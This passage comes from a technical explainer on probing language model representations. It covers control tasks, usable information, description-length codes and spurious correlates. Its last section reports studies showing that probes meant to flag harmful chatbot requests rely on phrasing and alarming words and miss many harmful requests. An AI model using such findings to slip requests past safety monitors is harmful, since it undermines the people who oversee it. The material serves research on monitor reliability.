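- The controls have to be perfectly random, so that the control labels are unrelated to the representation and the control vectors are unrelated to the real labels.
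- Both methods have to use the same probe settings, so that their errors on the real task cancel out.

The second condition fails for the controls that the original papers used. A word always has the same control tag, so a linear probe on ELMo could predict 71% of the tags correctly. The fastText vectors are even further from random, since they leave only 0.39 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about English parts of speech.

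Selectivity and gain do not agree much in experiments either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT under more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by accuracy-based selectivity and by gain. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one method gave correlations just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18. A more natural reading is that all these rankings are nearly unrelated. The correlations do not support the empirical part of Belinkov's report that the two criteria are almost equivalent theoretically and empirically.

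### Ways to measure ease

The main reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that probing was never meant to measure mutual information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out in *Conditional probing* (2021) that giving every sentence its own serial number would preserve as much information as BERT does. BERT is more useful because it has already done some of the computation needed to find the property.

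Several measures try to capture this, and each requires researchers to make choices before they start:

| Measure | What it estimates | What researchers have to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Everything the representation reveals about the label | Nothing about the probe |
| Gain | What is lost when a control function reduces the representation | The control function |
| Usable information | What the best probe of a certain kind can extract | The family of probes |
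| Conditional usable information | What the representation adds when the probe also has a baseline | The family and the baseline |
| Accuracy-complexity curve | The best accuracy at each level of complexity | The family, the measure of complexity and its range |
| Bayesian mutual information | What a learner can extract after seeing certain examples | The family, the learner's prior beliefs and the examples |

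### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of encrypted messages. A spy with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so in Shannon's theory they contain as much information as the plain text, even though they are useless to anyone with limited computing power.

Their solution is to limit the reader to a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can reach:

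H_V(T | R) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f[R](T)]

The notation f[R](T) means the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label after seeing R, and "inf" means the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. Usable information is then

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T) is the lowest loss without the representation. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the first layer in the two-bit example has 0 bits of usable information and the second has 1 bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information.

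Researchers can estimate linearly usable information by training a linear probe as usual and subtracting its held-out cross-entropy from the entropy of the labels. The result can be a good estimate of linearly usable information even when it badly underestimates mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate's error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, as long as the family of predictors is not too complex. Mutual information between high-dimensional vectors, by contrast, is hard to estimate.

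Some recent work still uses the older terminology. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, treats the performance of a logistic regression as an approximation to mutual information, although the probe can use only linearly readable information. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, is closer to the newer view, defining probing as a test of whether a restricted family of classifiers, usually linear, can recover a property.

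The theory does not specify which family of probes to use. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. The structural probe, for example, tests the hypothesis that distances in a parse tree match squared distances between word vectors after a linear map. Stating the hypothesis makes the choice explicit but does not justify it. A researcher who calls information "usable" still has to explain why it matters that, for instance, a linear probe can use it.

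### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score can also hide information. For example, a representation might distinguish "play" the noun from "play" the verb but have lost the usual part of speech of every unambiguous word. A probe on it would score far below the word-lookup baseline, so the representation would appear to add nothing.

Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the baseline B to both probes. One probe receives B joined to the representation R, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates

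I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

The representation then only has to supply information that the probe family cannot read from the baseline. A layer therefore also gets credit for making information in the word embeddings easier to read.

They used linear probes on ELMo, with its word-embedding layer as the baseline. The results are in bits:

| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
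|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, conditioning on the embeddings halves layer 1's lead over layer 2 but does not reverse it. This partly supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 1 benefits from being close to the word embeddings. It does not support the stronger idea that layer 2 is better, which selectivity had suggested.

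In RoBERTa, simple subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that mainly the information already in the embeddings fades, while the information missing from them lasts much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment. For part of speech, at least, a falling curve in the upper layers may reflect a loss of information about word identity more than about grammar.

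A conditional score can still mislead when the data changes. When Garg moved to a new kind of data, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the largest gain a linear method could get from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33.

### Accuracy-complexity curves

Researchers can use many probes and report the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity instead of choosing one probe family. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keep the probes that no other probe beats on both, which form the Pareto frontier. They use the area under this frontier, which they call the Pareto hypervolume, to summarize each representation in one number.

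For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix W or by its nuclear norm ‖W‖_*, the sum of its singular values. To get probes of different complexity, they vary λ in

total cross-entropy + λ‖W‖_*

One test for MLP probes shuffles the labels and measures how many the probe can memorise. Unlike a control task, it can give two occurrences of the same word different labels, and it computes the score on the training data.

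When probe complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, the simplest probes did best on one-hot representations, which only identify the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT on part of speech at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues take this as evidence that simplicity alone is a bad goal and that part-of-speech labelling is too easy, since looking up each word in a dictionary already scores 86% in English.

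Part of the result may come from the measure itself. The researchers trained the one-hot vectors together with the probe, so those vectors, which the norm does not count, stored some of what the probe learned. The norm also depends on the scale of the representation. If every vector were ten times as long, weights a tenth of the size would give the same predictions and look simpler.

The researchers then tried a harder task, finding every word's parent in the parse tree. They measured complexity by how well the probe could memorise shuffled parents. A higher hypervolume is better:

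| Language | One-hot | Random word vectors | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Basque | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Marathi | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

On the harder task, BERT is clearly ahead in English, Finnish and Basque, and slightly ahead in Turkish. The exception is Marathi, which has very little training data. Changing the task seems to have separated the representations more than the curves did.

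### Information for a learner with limited data

A representation can also be easy to read in the sense that a probe needs few examples to learn from it. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, build this into the definition of information. Their reader is a learner who starts with prior beliefs about the right weights for a probe and updates them after seeing a dataset d_N of N examples. Bayesian mutual information is

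I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

The first H_θ is the learner's expected loss on new cases without the representation R, and the second is its expected loss with R. Unlike Shannon's mutual information, their difference can rise when the learner gets more data or when a network processes the input. It can also be negative, because a learner with few examples may learn a false pattern from R and predict worse than it would without R.

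The two-bit example shows why processing can help even an MLP. An MLP trained on unlimited examples gets 1 bit from either layer. If it has only a few examples, it will probably do better on the second layer, where it can copy the answer from one coordinate, than on the first, where it has to learn the exclusive-or.

As the dataset grows, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information if the learner's family of models includes the true probabilities, and usable information if it does not (under some technical conditions). The earlier conclusion that all contextual representations are equally informative therefore applies only when the dataset is very large. Researchers can compare representations by how quickly their learning curves rise.

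Pimentel and Cotterell plotted such curves in four languages, with datasets from a single example up to the whole treebank. In English, ALBERT, a relative of BERT, gave information about parts of speech with fewer examples than BERT or RoBERTa needed. Random word vectors gave much less information than fastText at first and slowly approached it as the datasets grew. With very few examples of dependency labels, BERT and its relatives gave negative information while fastText gave positive information, probably because the learner overfitted their longer vectors.

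In practice, the researchers fitted a single MLP with a penalty on large weights instead of averaging over all the weights a Bayesian learner would consider plausible, so the curves are close to ordinary learning curves for a regularised probe. The curves also depend on the penalty, the architecture and the order of the examples. Each curve gives a value for each dataset size, whereas codelength combines a probe's losses as the training set grows into a single number of bits.

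## Minimum description length as a measure of effort

Zhang and Bowman found a clearer gap between trained and untrained networks when they gave their probes less training data, and Hewitt and Liang found a clearer gap between real and random tags when they used smaller probes. But they had to choose how much data to use or how small to make the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep the large probe and all the data, and include the effort of learning the task in the score. Their measure is codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the representations but not the trained probe.

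### Sending labels with a probe

Alice has n representations x₁, …, xₙ and their labels y₁, …, yₙ. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

If there are K possible labels and Alice ignores the representations, she can spend log₂ K bits on each label. This is the uniform code:

L_unif = n log₂ K

With 45 part-of-speech tags, it costs 5.49 bits per label.

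A probe can shorten the message, because an efficient code uses fewer bits for likely labels. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives a label probability p, that label takes about −log₂ p bits. The cost of all the labels is

L_p = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

This is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the examples instead of averaged, so training a probe amounts to looking for a short code.

The compression ratio is the uniform codelength divided by the actual one. It can be high just because one label is much more common than the others. If 90% of the labels in a two-class task are the same, Alice needs an average of only 0.47 bits per label without using the representations, which gives a compression ratio of 2.1. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021), which uses codelength to study datasets, therefore takes a code based on the label frequencies as its baseline.

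The sum so far leaves out the bits Alice needs to send Bob the probe. A probe that had memorised every label would reduce the message to almost no bits, but Alice would still have to send the probe itself. Voita and Titov use two codes that also account for the probe.

### The variational code

Alice could send the probe's weights first and the labels second, but the weights alone can take more bits than the uniform code for all the labels. The largest probe in the experiments below has about 2.1 million weights, which would take 66 million bits at 32 bits each, while the uniform code takes only 5.2 million.

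Most weights do not need that much precision. In the variational code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the weights. Alice then describes a distribution β instead of exact values, and the codelength is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} [Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term is the description length of the weights, measured by how far β is from the prior. The second is the expected description length of the labels when the weights θ are sampled from β. Training adjusts β to minimise the total.

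Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Encoding the weight takes 0 bits if its distribution stays at the prior. If its mean moves to 1, encoding it takes 3.3 bits with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.6 bits with a standard deviation of 0.01. Extra precision shortens the total description only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weight.

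Voita and Titov used a prior that favours removing whole neurons, so training also produces a smaller probe.

### The online code

In the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed and the training procedure. She sends the first block of labels with the uniform code, and both of them train a probe on it. Since they do exactly the same thing, they get the same probe, which Alice uses to encode the second block. They then train a new probe on both blocks, and so on:

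L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θᵢ}(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

Here t₁ to t_S are the points where the blocks end, and θᵢ are the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 two-class labels, split into blocks at 100, 200 and 400. The probe learns quickly from only one of the two representations.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has learned from | Bits per label, fast | Bits, fast | Bits per label, slow | Bits, slow |
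|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.85 | 170 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.25 | 150 |
| Total | | | 240 | | 515 |

The uniform code would take 1,000 bits, so the compression ratios are 4.2 and 1.9. After training on all 1,000 labels, the two probes might well have the same accuracy. The second codelength would still be more than twice the first, because the second probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

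The online code also gives a rough estimate of how many bits it takes to describe the probe itself. Suppose a probe trained on all the labels in the fast case would encode them at 0.08 bits each, or 80 bits in total. The other 160 bits in the online code are needed because Bob doesn't have that probe from the start.

Voita and Titov put the first break after 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total at each later break, so the last probe is trained on the first half of the labels and encodes the second half. The online code is easier to implement, since it needs only an ordinary probe and several training runs. The variational code requires a different kind of probe, but it lets researchers see which of the probe's neurons remain after pruning.

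### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov first repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, including the control task, which gives each word type a random tag. They used the MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, one of the least selective probes in the original study. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second. A kbit here is 1,024 bits, so the uniform code for the 950,028 training labels takes 5,095 kbits.

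| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code, kbits | Online code, kbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the accuracies for real and random tags are less than 6 points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. The variational code uses an average of 0.09 bits for each real tag and 0.51 for each random one.

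At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags have a longer codelength. Voita and Titov describe this as a case where codelength is correct and accuracy is not. That seems a little unfair, because the difference in accuracy is real. Layer 0 has no information about context, which some real tags depend on and no random tag does, so a probe that has learned the random tags can predict them better. The longer codelength shows that learning them took much more effort.

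The variational probes show this effort in their size. Each started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. After training, these were left:

| ELMo layer | Real task: inputs, first hidden layer, second hidden layer | Control task: inputs, first hidden layer, second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

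For layer 1, the remaining units have about 40,000 weights on the real task and 307,000 on the control task. The smaller probe was still 97.7% accurate. Hewitt and Liang had to try several sizes to find a suitable one, whereas here training determined the size.

On the real task, both codes are shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2, although selectivity was higher for layer 2. This does not settle which layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suspected that layer 1 does well because its vectors make the word easy to identify. The control codelengths are consistent with that, since random tags take 470 kbits to encode from layer 1 and 612 from layer 2. If we subtract the real codelength from the control codelength, a difference similar to selectivity, layer 2 again scores higher, with 509 kbits to layer 1's 385.

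### How far the results are stable

Voita and Titov argue that codelength is more stable than accuracy. In one test, they trained the probes with five random seeds. With one seed, accuracy on real tags was 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, which reversed the ranking. The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart with every seed.

This is a practical advantage, but some of it probably comes from using more data. With 56,684 words in the test set, an accuracy of about 97.4% has a margin of error of 0.13 points, roughly the size of the differences between the layers. Codelength adds up losses over nearly 17 times as many labels. It would be fairer to compare codelength with accuracy, or average cross-entropy, on an equally large test set.

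Second, they tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units in each. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on random tags than on real ones for all but the two probes with 50 units. The real task had the shorter codelength in all ten settings, whichever code they used.

Accuracy on the real task barely varied, though. At layer 0 it stayed between 93.5% and 93.7%, and it was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 in all ten settings. Nearly all the variation came from the control task, whose codelengths also varied. At layer 2, the online code for random tags ranged from 696 to 1,016 kbits and was longest for the narrowest probes. The experiment therefore supports the order of the two tasks much better than the size of the gap between them. It also covers only MLP probes on one real task and one network.

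*PolyPythias* (2025) examines variation from the network's own random seed, which these tests leave out. It covers fifty training runs of language models, and its probing measures include F1 and an efficiency measure that draws on Voita and Titov. Token representations remained similar across seeds.

### Trained and untrained ELMo

In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights above them. They used seven of the edge probing tasks, in which the probe predicts the label of one or two marked spans. Each cell lists the trained network's result first, and codelengths are in kbits.

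| Task | Accuracy, layer 1 | Variational, layer 1 | Online, layer 1 | Variational, layer 2 | Online, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 | 252 / 273 | 216 / 294 |
| Constituents | 86.4% / 77.6% | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 | 719 / 875 | 680 / 1,074 |
| Dependencies | 94.0% / 90.3% | 80 / 103 | 74 / 106 | 94 / 103 | 82 / 106 |
| Entities | 95.0% / 93.5% | 27 / 34 | 27 / 35 | 30 / 34 | 26 / 35 |
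| Semantic roles | 91.9% / 84.4% | 228 / 306 | 212 / 365 | 272 / 306 | 245 / 363 |
| Coreference | 92.9% / 90.7% | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |
| Relations | 75.2% / 69.1% | 8.0 / 9.7 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 8.4 / 9.7 | 8.6 / 11.7 |

The trained network has the shorter codelength in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The exception is coreference at layer 2, where the trained network has a longer variational code (56.8 against 54.3) but a shorter online code (55 against 65).

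For coreference, adding random layers to the word embeddings shortens the variational code but lengthens the online code. From the word embeddings alone, the variational code takes 57.4 kbits and the online code takes 60. A possible reason for the difference is that the online code includes losses from probes trained on very few examples, which may perform worst on scrambled vectors.

The two codes also differ, to a smaller extent, on the trained layers. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on every task, which is true of the variational code. But the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 for entities and relations, and accuracy on those tasks is also higher at layer 2. Voita and Titov call the general agreement between the codes rather surprising, because Blier and Ollivier found in 2018 that variational codes compressed image labels much less well than online ones.

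It is less clear that codelength separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. Accuracy was higher for the trained network on every task at both layers. The margins look small because the scores are close to 100%, but the trained network's probe makes 49% fewer errors on part of speech at layer 1, while its variational code is only 23% shorter. On all seven tasks, errors at layer 1 fall by a larger percentage than the variational codelength does.

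Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, suggest that the problem often lies in the test data. Many test items also occur in the training data, so a probe can get them right by memorizing the training data. By their count, memorization is enough to get 70.5% of the items right in one dataset of named entities, but only 3.4% of the relations.

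One study trained ordinary linear and MLP probes on BERT, RoBERTa and copies with random weights, then removed the items that a probe could have memorised. In 11 of 17 datasets, accuracy fell further for the random networks than for the trained ones. When the task was to divide a sentence into phrases, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 12% of its original value on BERT and by 25% on the random copy. The study concludes that codelength probes are not "inherently better" at testing what a network encodes. Where memorising is the problem, using a harder test set is simpler than measuring codelength, but it does not measure how many examples the probe needed.

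Codelength can also miss differences between trained networks. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) computed online codelengths for constituents on versions of CoVe, a network trained to translate. Better models had shorter codelengths overall, but versions with cross-entropies from 1.9 to 2.5 had indistinguishable ones.

### What researchers still have to choose

Researchers who measure codelength don't have to search for the right probe size, but they still have to choose a family of probes, as they do when they measure usable information. The variational code also requires a prior, and Voita and Titov tried only one. A prior that suits one representation better than another will shorten the first representation's code.

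The online codelength depends on the order of the examples and on the break points. The relation dataset has 19 classes and 6,851 training examples, so a first block of 0.1% contains only about seven labels. A probe that overfits seven examples may be confident and wrong on the next block. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.001, encoding that label takes 10 bits, compared with 4.2 under the uniform code.

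*Rissanen Data Analysis* therefore starts with 64 examples and reports the average over five random seeds. It also tunes each probe on a tenth of the labels already sent, since those are the only labels Bob has.

The training method also affects the codelength. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, compared ways of computing online codelengths for image classification. For the same amount of computation, updating a single network continuously while mixing in old examples gave shorter codelengths than training a new network for each block. Their codelengths were much shorter than earlier ones for the same datasets. An online codelength is therefore only an upper limit on what a better learner could achieve, and comparing two published figures makes little sense unless the researchers trained their probes in the same way.

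*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies this kind of continuous training to probes on Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. According to the paper, a selective probe should shorten the code for the real task but not for the control task, which should take about as many bits as the uniform code or more. This is reasonable if every example has its own random label, but it would be wrong for Hewitt and Liang's control task, where a word gets the same random tag each time it appears. A probe on ELMo's first layer compressed those tags elevenfold.

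### The size of the dataset

The most serious objection to codelength is that it depends on the size of the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's held-out loss against the number of training examples. The usual probe score is the curve's value at the dataset's size, and codelength is the area under the curve up to that point. If the curves for two representations cross, either measure can favour one representation on a small dataset and the other on a large one.

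This happened when they repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. The codelengths are in nats, which are 1.44 bits each:

| Training examples | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

With 461 examples, the word embeddings have the shortest code. With 474,838, they have by far the longest.

Dividing by the uniform codelength does not remove the effect of dataset size. In the earlier example, the fast learner had a compression ratio of 4.2 on 1,000 labels. If Alice had 9,000 more to send at the same 0.1 bits each, the total would be 1,140 bits and the ratio would rise to 8.8, with the same representation and the same probe. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the ratio to compare how well models encode the sounds of several languages, because it puts datasets of different sizes on a common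 scale. However, a larger dataset can still get a higher ratio just because it is larger. Readers also have to check how each paper defines the ratio. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) divides the online codelength by the uniform one, so lower values mean more compression.

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss ε instead of the size of the dataset. Let L(i) be the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples. One measure is the number of examples the probe needs to reach the target:

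ε sample complexity = min {n : L(n) ≤ ε}

The other, surplus description length, adds up only the loss above the target:

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

Suppose the target in the earlier example is 0.2 bits per label. The fast learner reaches it after 200 labels. Its surplus is 0.8 bits for each of the first 100 labels and 0.2 bits for each of the next 100, a total of 100 bits. Sending more labels adds nothing to this total. The slow learner has not reached the target after 400 labels. Its surplus so far is 315 bits, which is a lower bound on the final value.

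Being able to report "not enough data" is a clear improvement. With 461 examples, no ELMo layer reached a target of 0.1 nats, so the measures could not rank the layers. With all the data, layer 1 reached it after about 238,000 examples and layer 2 after about 475,000, while layer 0 never did.

However, the ranking can depend on the target loss. Whitney and colleagues give an example, although they use it to criticise the older measures. The label says whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of d bits is odd or even. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong, say, 10% of the time, and the other is the d bits themselves. The copy gives a loss of 0.47 bits almost immediately and can never do better. The raw bits are useless at first, but a suitable learner can work out the subset after somewhat more than d examples and then makes no mistakes. The copy is therefore better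 for a target of 0.5 bits, but only the raw bits can reach a target of 0.1. Researchers have to say what loss counts as solving the task.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the target with the held-out loss L_test of the final model:

EDL = L_online − n · L_test

EDL was designed for fine-tuning, which means training a network further on a specific task. It is meant to distinguish bringing out an ability the network already has from teaching it a new one. A small EDL on a task the network ends up doing well suggests that it mostly had the ability before fine-tuning.

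The formula closely resembles the one Voita and Titov use to derive the probe's share of the codelength from the online code, except that the final loss comes from new examples instead of the training data. This matters when the labels are random. A large probe can memorise a random label for every training example, so subtracting its training loss would suggest that it had learned a great deal. It does no better on new examples than it did before training, so the EDL is close to zero. Like codelength, EDL depends on the training algorithm and the order of the examples.

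### Predicting what a fine-tuned model learns

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether codelength predicts which of two features a model picks up in fine-tuning.

They trained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A target feature t, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, always gave the right answer. A spurious feature s, such as whether the noun just before the verb is singular, occurred together with t in the original training data. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. The researchers then added sentences with only s, such as the same sentence with "wounds", which show that s is not enough to make a sentence grammatical. They measured the smallest share of these counterexamples that made the model nearly perfect, with an F-score above 0.99.

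Their predictor was relative extractability, the online codelength of the spurious feature divided by that of the target feature. A high value means the target is comparatively easy to learn. Over 20 pairs of features, the models needed a smaller share of counterexamples when relative extractability was higher. The Spearman correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for the text-generating model T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

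Experiments on sequences of ten numbers showed the same pattern more clearly. The spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether it contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the model made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first and last numbers were the same, the model kept relying on the presence of a 2 even with many counterexamples.

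The codelength of that harder target was 398 kbits for 200,000 two-class labels, about twice the length of the uniform code. Lovering and colleagues explain that this happened because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted. A codelength this long still shows that the feature is hard to learn, but it is not a sensible measure of how much information the model contains about the feature.

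The researchers measured these codelengths while fine-tuning the whole model, whereas a probe is usually trained on a frozen network. The experiments therefore compare two kinds of fine-tuning, which makes it less surprising that, when two features are available, the model prefers the one it learns more quickly in isolation. They don't show whether codelengths from a frozen network would predict the choice as well. Lovering and colleagues also point out that they have not established a causal link, which would require making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and checking whether the model then relies on it more.

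## Whether the probe reads the named concept or a correlate

Lovering and colleagues built their own sentences, so they knew which two features a model could use to get the right answer. Researchers who train a probe usually don't know all the features that could predict their labels. They name the probe after its labels, but training only fits the probe to separate the labelled examples by their activations. If another property varies with the label in the data, the probe may read that property instead, or a mixture of the two.

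Suppose researchers want a probe for whether a review is positive. In their data, all the positive reviews are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants. The network stores sentiment in one coordinate, as 1 for positive or −1 for negative, and topic in another, as 3 for films or −3 for restaurants. The difference between the class means is (2, 6), so the probe's score is 2 × sentiment + 6 × topic, with a threshold of 0.

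| Review | Vector | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | (1, 3) | 20 | positive |
| Negative, restaurant | (−1, −3) | −20 | negative |
| Positive, restaurant | (1, −3) | −16 | negative (wrong) |
| Negative, film | (−1, 3) | 16 | positive (wrong) |

The probe gets 100% on held-out reviews of the same two kinds and 0% on the other two, although the network stores sentiment perfectly.

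The measures from earlier sections would not reveal that the probe reads topic instead of sentiment. If the network learned about topics in training, the probe would still do better on it than on an untrained copy. Selectivity would not expose the problem either, because it compares the real labels with random ones, which are unrelated to both topic and sentiment. Codelength would be short because topic is easy to learn, even though it is the wrong property. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), accurate linear probes for concepts often rely heavily on features that predict the concept but are not necessary for it.

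### Truth and matching

A truth probe can make the same kind of mistake. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10. Chance is 0.5, so the probes were ranking false statements above true ones.

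The researchers conclude that these early probes mainly capture polarity, meaning whether a statement is negated. But polarity alone could not have separated the training statements, because none of them was negated. The reversal on negated statements makes more sense if the probes detect whether the city and the country belong together, since a match makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false. Probes on the middle layers classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, so by then the model had probably combined information about the match with information about the negation. Testing on affirmative statements alone would have given near-perfect scores for both the early and middle layers.

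### Probes for malicious requests

Several groups have proposed using probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how well such probes generalise. They trained a probe on Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, using harmful requests from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another. It was 99.6% accurate on held-out examples of the same kind, but only 29.5% accurate on HarmBench and 34.2% on AdvBench. Those two datasets contain only harmful requests, so the probe missed about two-thirds of them.

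Accuracy could fall like this because the probe's direction no longer separates harmful from harmless requests, or because all the scores have shifted and the old threshold is now in the wrong place. Accuracy on a dataset with only one label doesn't show which happened.

For comparison, the researchers trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequencies of words and short word sequences. Their accuracy on held-out data of the same kind ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. The datasets are therefore nearly solvable without a neural network, so the probe's 99.6% accuracy is unimpressive. This doesn't show that the probe relied on the same words as the classifiers.

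The next test addressed that more directly. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it paraphrase the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing. The correct label for both versions is "harmless". These are the results for AdvBench, with probes trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions:

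| Model | Original requests | Harmless versions | Paraphrased harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged at least 73% of the harmless versions as malicious, but far fewer after paraphrasing, so they seem to have relied heavily on phrasing. They also relied on alarming words, giving false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions about things like killing a Python process. Changing the layer or the type of classifier did not solve the problem.

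Some of the harmless versions may read like misspelled harmful requests, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that resembled the originals in sound or form, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Paraphrasing could have corrected these apparent misspellings as well as changed the phrasing.

The study is about how these probes generalise, and it does not show that the models fail to represent harm. When asked directly, the same three models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. Harm and phrasing went together in the probes' training data, so training did not favour harm over phrasing. However, the comparison with direct questioning used the original requests, so it does not establish that the models can tell the harmless versions from the harmful ones.

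In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, a dataset that separates harm from vocabulary better. It contrasts questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos tested the probes only on types of question that were not in their training data. Across four models, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier's. On prompts from other sources, the lead was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes therefore detect more than vocabulary, but they still respond partly to the appearance of harm.

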